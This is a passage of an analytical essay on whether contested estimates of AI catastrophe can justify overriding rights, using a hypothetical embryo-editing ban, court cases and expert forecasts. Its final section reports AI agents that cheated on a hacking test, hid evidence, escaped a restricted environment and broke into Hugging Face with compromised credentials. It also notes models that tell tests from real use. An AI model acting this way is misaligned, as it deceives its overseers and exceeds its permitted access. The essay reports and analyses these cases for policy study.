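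Suppose the legislature adopts a rule of acting against anything that could kill a tenth of humanity by a scientifically plausible route. The rule would justify some action on AI. It would not justify blocking embryo editing on the ground that it would injure some of the edited children, since that harm is far below the rule's threshold. But the sponsors of embryo editing claim that more intelligent people would be better at making AI safe, and it is about as plausible that they would be better at building dangerous AI. If the first claim is plausible enough to justify embryo editing under the rule, the second is plausible enough to justify blocking it, so the proposal fails Steel's test. Testing AI systems before release would pass more easily, because nobody has a comparably plausible account of how testing would kill a tenth of humanity.

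In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019), H. Orri Stefánsson proves that, given some standard conditions on rational choice, plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Defenders of these versions must give up the special priority of avoiding catastrophe, refuse all such trade-offs, or reject one of the conditions.

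An example shows how the three conflict. If a legislature always prefers the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, it must refuse a cure for cancer that raises that chance by one in a trillion. To avoid this, it might treat chances less than half a percentage point apart as equal, and then decide by the other benefits.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 1 |
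| B | 1.4% | 2 |
| C | 1.8% | 3 |

The chances for A and B count as equal, so B is better because its other benefits are greater. C is better than B for the same reason. But A is better than C, because their chances differ by 0.8 percentage points, which is too much to count as equal. So whichever option the legislature picks, it will think another one better.

Steel and Paul Bartha defend the priority of avoiding catastrophe in *Trade-offs and the Precautionary Principle* (2023). They use lexicographic utilities, which rank outcomes much as a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. They therefore reject continuity, the condition that a small enough chance of the worst outcome is always worth taking for a better chance of the best one. In return, the ranking is never circular. Their approach also answers Sunstein, because when every option could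 lead to catastrophe, the legislature can choose the one least likely to do so.

That answer is less useful when experts dispute the chances. And if catastrophe alone comes first in the ranking, any reduction in its probability, however small, would justify infringing any number of rights. To avoid this, a legislature that cares about rights would have to rank serious infringements alongside catastrophe, and would then be back to weighing one against the other.

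### Climate rulings and scientific agreement

Courts have gone furthest in requiring action against future harm where scientists agree. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to dangerous heatwaves. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life because it had failed to set adequate limits on its emissions and had missed an earlier target.

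The judges took the science from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They also set an undemanding test for whether action would help. The women had to show only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that more action by Switzerland would have spared them. The Court was deciding when a state must protect people's rights, so its test does not directly apply to embryo editing, where the question is when a state may infringe a child's right in order to protect others.

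The International Court of Justice also relied on the IPCC's reports, which it treated as the best available science, in its July 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. It held unanimously that countries have legal duties to protect the climate. It also held that a country acting with due care should not use remaining scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay.

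Climate scientists still disagree about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, and the IPCC's likely range is 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius. But emissions need to fall whichever figure in that range is right, so the courts did not have to choose one. AI experts have no comparable agreement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by some 30 countries, found that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI. A court could cite it to show that the danger is a serious subject of research, but not to show that any particular measure is necessary.

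### Cases about AI

As of mid-November 2026, no court appears to have weighed evidence of an AI catastrophe against an individual right in a published ruling, though several cases have come close.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a possible way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers.

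Legion, an American legal software company with Canadian developers, sued the government less than two weeks later. It said that losing Fable 5 caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Legion dropped its claims (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so no judge had to decide whether the evidence justified the order. Even a ruling might have included little about catastrophe, because by "existential" Legion meant that it might go out of business.

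Two courts ruled on a dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's measures were illegal and baseless and violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She noted that the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newest model in sensitive work, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). However, a divided appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Both rulings were about how far judges should trust a government's claim of danger, though the danger in this case was not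 an AI catastrophe.

The closest thing to a decision on catastrophe came from a jury. In February 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn and other members of the group Stop AI chained the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat in front of them. At her trial in 2026, she pleaded necessity, arguing that AI might lead to human extinction. Under California law, this defense requires the defendant to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, among other things, that she acted to prevent a significant and imminent evil and had no reasonable legal alternative.

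The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified in her defence, but the jury found her guilty on all four charges. She received two weeks in jail, although the judge dismissed one charge because of free-speech concerns (Gazetteer SF, *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors doubted the danger. They may have accepted all of Russell's testimony and still thought that chaining a door would not prevent the danger he described. The protesters also had a legal alternative, because the police had told them they could continue on a public sidewalk a few feet away (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026).

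Two pending cases could show more fully how courts act when experts disagree about catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Florida asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The complaint cites past cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could one day destroy humanity (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

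The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to public health and enjoyment (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). A judge could therefore grant them some relief based on the past attacks, without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. In the collider case, the American government called the feared catastrophe speculative. If this case depends on whether AI might kill everyone, the companies will find it awkward to make the same argument, because their own leaders have expressed that fear in public.

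## Whether contested estimates can meet the standard

An opponent of embryo editing might think that the sponsors lose as soon as their advisers disagree. She could argue as follows.

1. A legislature may override a right only if it has a well-supported belief that the risk is above the required level.
2. A belief is not well supported if comparable experts still reject it after sharing their evidence.
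3. Comparable experts have shared their evidence about AI catastrophe, and many still reject the high estimates.
4. So a legislature may not override a right on the strength of those estimates.

If she is right, her conclusion applies to much more than embryo editing. No government could override anyone's rights because of a high estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe until the experts agreed. Eight weeks of argument in 2023 hardly changed either side's views.

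### Whether there is time to wait for good evidence

One objection is that good evidence may arrive too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm they hoped to prevent may come first. A United Nations scientific panel described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

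Bengio and colleagues say that evidence about AI comes slowly because the systems change quickly, companies keep much of what they know to themselves, and tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in use. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

The opponent's requirement of clear evidence has a real drawback. If that evidence appeared only five years before a catastrophe, a legislature could still restrict AI companies in time, but it could not benefit from embryo editing, because the children would be too young to help.

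But she asks only for a well-supported belief about the risk, which is much less than conclusive evidence of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that we don't need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. Physics strongly supports that prediction. The evidence dilemma is a good reason not to wait for observed harm, but it doesn't show that a legislature may act on a poorly supported forecast.

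The dilemma also includes the danger of acting too early, which is especially serious here because a legislature can't undo the edits, though it can repeal a useless rule about AI companies.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now. If companies have to register their most powerful systems, report incidents and let outsiders assess the risks, they will produce the missing evidence. The main drawback is that some companies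 will do more paperwork than regulators intended.

A legislature could therefore respond to the evidence dilemma by adopting process rules immediately, while still requiring a well-supported belief before it overrides the child's right.

### Whether dissenters get a veto

The opponent's claim about dissent has an uncomfortable precedent in the tobacco industry. Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. In 1954 American cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the link, although research they funded privately supported it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes a tobacco executive as saying "Doubt is our product". The companies also backed research organisations that kept calling for more studies. The first federal regulation came in 1966 and required only a one-line warning on each packet.

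Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe similar campaigns over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which Casper and colleagues cite. If dissent alone made a belief unsupported, any industry that could pay for dissent could block a measure it disliked. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run his company's campaign and later turned against it. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

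The opponent can answer that she counts only experts who have shared their evidence, and the cigarette companies hid theirs. Their disagreement was also insincere, since their own research had confirmed the harm. This is a fair answer, but a legislature in 1960 could not have known that the companies were hiding this evidence. Much of what they knew came out through lawsuits decades later.

Some people who want strong evidence before governments regulate AI have a financial interest in the matter. Casper and colleagues examined an article whose 17 authors wanted a high evidentiary standard for "highly committal" AI policy, and report that five of them had company ties that the article did not disclose. The article now carries a note that it omits some affiliations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites researchers who argue that AI companies, like tobacco and fossil fuel companies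 before them, influence science by funding it and by controlling the data and computing power that scientists need.

None of this shows that doubt about AI catastrophe is insincere. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against assuming that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were among the most doubtful, and they could win money for being accurate.

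People can also manufacture alarm. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that talk of extinction distracts the public from the growing power of a few technology companies and lets those companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. Whatever the companies' motives, a legislature that ignored all dissent would give great power to anyone who could produce a frightening forecast.

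The opponent's claim is therefore partly right but too strong. A belief can still be well supported if nine independent experts accept it and one equally good expert rejects it, but usually not if they split five to five. The more sincere and informed dissent there is, and the more independent the dissenters are, the less confident a legislature should be.

It is harder to say who counts as a comparable expert. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on views about history than on technical knowledge. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually stops improving, but thinks new ones take over in time to keep overall progress exponential. A historian may be as well placed as an engineer to judge this, so there are more dissenters the legislature should consider. Fisher and Severini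 also think that people who call the transformation inevitable have a great deal to prove, but an adviser who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent is making a much weaker claim.

### Whether the experts agree on a minimum

An adviser who rejects an estimate of 10 percent may still accept that the risk is high enough to act on. If the legislature required a risk of only 0.1 percent before acting, our two advisers would agree that the risk exceeds that threshold. Similarly, one sceptic in the 2023 discussions called both 1 percent and 25 percent too high.

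Real experts, however, don't all agree that the risk is above some minimum. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that in one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In the paper's own survey, which put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers, the median answer was 10 percent and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Language models learn from much of the same text, so 3.5 percent should not be treated as a minimum confirmed by 241 independent advisers.

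Experts agree more about lesser harms than about catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues studied 24 kinds of AI risk and found that experts' median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", while the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that researchers who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree on the need for better ways to measure AI systems. Such agreement can justify more testing, but it gives little support to a measure whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

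An agreed minimum of 0.4 percent would also fall short of the 5 percent that the sponsors needed in our main example. For 0.4 percent to be enough, editing would need a 25 percent chance, instead of 2 percent, of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The experts have not agreed on any minimum for that chance, because the surveys had no question about it.

### Whether the probabilities have any basis

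Experts could agree on a minimum and still have no good reason for it. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that there is no good reason for any published estimate. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways.

One way to support an estimate is to point to similar cases in the past, as a car insurer does. Forecasters have compared human extinction through AI with the extinction of animals and with the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

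An estimate can also rest on a well-tested theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can use thousands of smaller impacts to estimate how often one happens. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

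The remaining way to support an estimate is to point to the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does too, except that she says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. Showing reliably that the second forecaster is worse would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and around a trillion with another.

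Their other objection is political. A government that limits people's freedom should be able to explain why, and it can't do that with a number the forecaster can't explain. They hold that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they place the burden of evidence on those who want the restriction. They look closely at reasons the estimates might be too high, such as the tendency of worried people to join the field, and deliberately set aside reasons the estimates might be too low.

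Defenders of forecasting reply that nobody can avoid estimating the risk. Even calling it "negligible" is an estimate, and people will understand that word differently. Governments already have to judge dangers with few precedents, such as the chance that a war will turn nuclear. When forecasters state a number, others can see how it changes with new evidence and which forecasters tend to be right about nearer events. A reader commenting on the essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

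These are good reasons to ask advisers for probabilities, and a legislature could use those probabilities to decide which dangers to investigate. But it would need a better reason to override a right. An adviser's feeling that the risk was about 10 percent would be a weak reason to give the edited child for withdrawing the child's protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Reporting rules for AI companies could qualify, but embryo editing could not, because if the risk is negligible it infringes the child's right without doing any good.

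Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told a reporter in September 2026 that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that people could in principle show them to be false (Scripps News). Koçak and colleagues report that the investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as unfalsifiable and said that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof.

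Taken literally, Khlaaf's demand would rule out any forecast of a 10 percent risk, since no single outcome can show it to be wrong. But others can test the facts behind a forecast, and a forecaster of AI catastrophe should be able to name some of those facts. Andreessen's rule also affects a warning that a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening less than a warning that it will happen, since the first claim is much less extraordinary.

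Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. He and others who share his view told the same reporter that the details of how AI would kill everyone don't matter, because a system that could improve itself would find methods we can't imagine. This is partly reasonable, since a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting any of the moves. But the novice is relying on the champion's record, and no superintelligent system has one. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called such appeals "handwaving" and said that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence. That seems a reasonable requirement for a measure that overrides a right, as long as evidence of danger counts as well as evidence of harm already done.

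### The embryo-editing proposal under each standard

The table shows how the main standards apply to the proposal, again assuming that the catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as the infringement and that editing has a 2 percent chance of averting it. Where the advisers are split, the legislature trusts them equally.

| Standard | Everyone accepts 0.4% | Everyone accepts 10% | Advisers split, burden on the sponsors | Advisers split, burden on the ban's defenders |
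|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected benefit exceeds the loss (a risk above 5%) | Keep the ban | Lift it | Lift it at an average of 5.2%, keep it at 2.1% | The same |
| The risk is more likely than not to be above 5% | Keep | Lift | Keep | Lift |
| Clear and convincing evidence that the risk is above 5% | Keep | Lift, if good evidence supports the 10% | Keep | Lift |
| The catastrophe is more likely than not to happen | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
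| The danger is imminent and nothing else can avert it | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Judge Hand's formula, if we assume the measure is certain to work (a risk above 0.1%) | Lift | Lift | Lift | Lift |

The sponsors win in every column only if we assume editing is certain to work, which nobody believes. They lose in the rows about catastrophe itself and about imminence, even if everyone accepts the worried adviser's figure. The advisers' disagreement changes the result in the other three rows.

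In two of those rows, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. When the legislature trusts both advisers equally, the evidence for and against a risk above 5 percent is exactly balanced, so whoever has to prove their case loses. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule can't settle who should bear the burden, because it protects only people's freedom to act. The ban restricts parents' freedom, which may favor the sponsors under that rule, but editing also does something to a child who has no chance to refuse.

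The table assumes that editing has a 2 percent chance of averting the catastrophe. The defenders would have great difficulty if they also had to disprove this. At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, lifting the ban is worthwhile if editing has more than a 1 percent chance of averting it. The defenders could hardly prove that the chance is lower, since almost nothing is known about it. The legislature would then lift the ban out of ignorance, and it is hard to see how not knowing whether editing would help could justify infringing the child's right.

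The estimates in the table also cover the whole period to 2100, including years when the edited children would be too young to help. Going by the medians Bloomberg reported for the LEAP experts, about three fifths of the risk to 2100 comes after 2050. Suppose the same is true of both advisers' estimates and the risk after 2050 is spread evenly over the years. Children conceived next year would be about 32 in 2060, when they might begin to have some influence.

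| Risk that editing could reduce | Sceptical adviser | Worried adviser | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it to 2100 | 0.4% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Only from 2050 | 0.24% | 6% | 3.1% |
| Only from 2060 | 0.19% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

If edited people can help only from 2060, even the worried adviser's figure falls below the required 5 percent. The defenders could then keep the ban under every standard in the table except the one that assumes editing is certain to work. This holds even if they bear the burden of proof, as long as they do not also have to disprove the 2 percent.

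This correction could be unfair to the sponsors in two ways. The estimates stop at 2100, but edited people and their descendants could help prevent later catastrophes. And if the 2 percent is already an average that includes catastrophes too early for the children to affect, lowering the risk as well would count the delay twice. The sponsors should say which years their figure covers.

### What proved facts could add

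The legislature would depend less on its advisers' numbers if the sponsors could prove facts about AI, just as English courts require a council to prove facts when it predicts harm to a child. An incident in July 2026 supplied some facts about AI. While OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, the agents used stolen or compromised credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*).

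The UN's scientific panel published a brief on the incident in September. It found that the agents had pursued a goal their developers never gave them, cheating on the test, and had tried hard to hide the evidence (Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*). They had also escaped from a restricted environment to reach the internet. According to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), the agents described the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning but took them anyway.

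This kind of evidence meets much of Khlaaf's demand, because investigators could have found that nothing of the sort had happened. It also shows how quickly a sceptical case can become outdated. In November 2025 El Louadi wrote that current models lacked the properties that would make catastrophic scenarios plausible. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems were not capable enough to escape human control permanently. By September Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, was saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system.

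The sponsors could therefore prove that AI agents sometimes knowingly break the rules and get past several safeguards at once, but this would not show that a catastrophe is likely. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and people eventually stopped them, though the panel warned that this gives no assurance about more capable agents.

Suppose the legislature accepts the sceptical adviser's estimate of 0.4 percent, or odds of 1 to 249. To raise that to 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, the legislature would need new evidence that is about 13 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The breach may be much weaker evidence than that, because we would also expect such incidents if engineers learn from them and keep AI under control. If the breach were three times as probable instead of 13, it would raise the sceptical adviser's estimate to only about 1.2 percent. It would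 raise the worried adviser's estimate from 10 percent to 25 percent, unless she had already allowed for incidents of this kind.

Even at 25 percent, the sponsors would still have to show that edited children would help, and the breach is no evidence of that. The panel traced it to failures in isolating the network, handling credentials, monitoring the agents and responding to what they did. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, said that people in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, though she cautioned that these may not be enough for more capable agents. Engineers and regulators can start work on these measures now, and none of them requires editing children.
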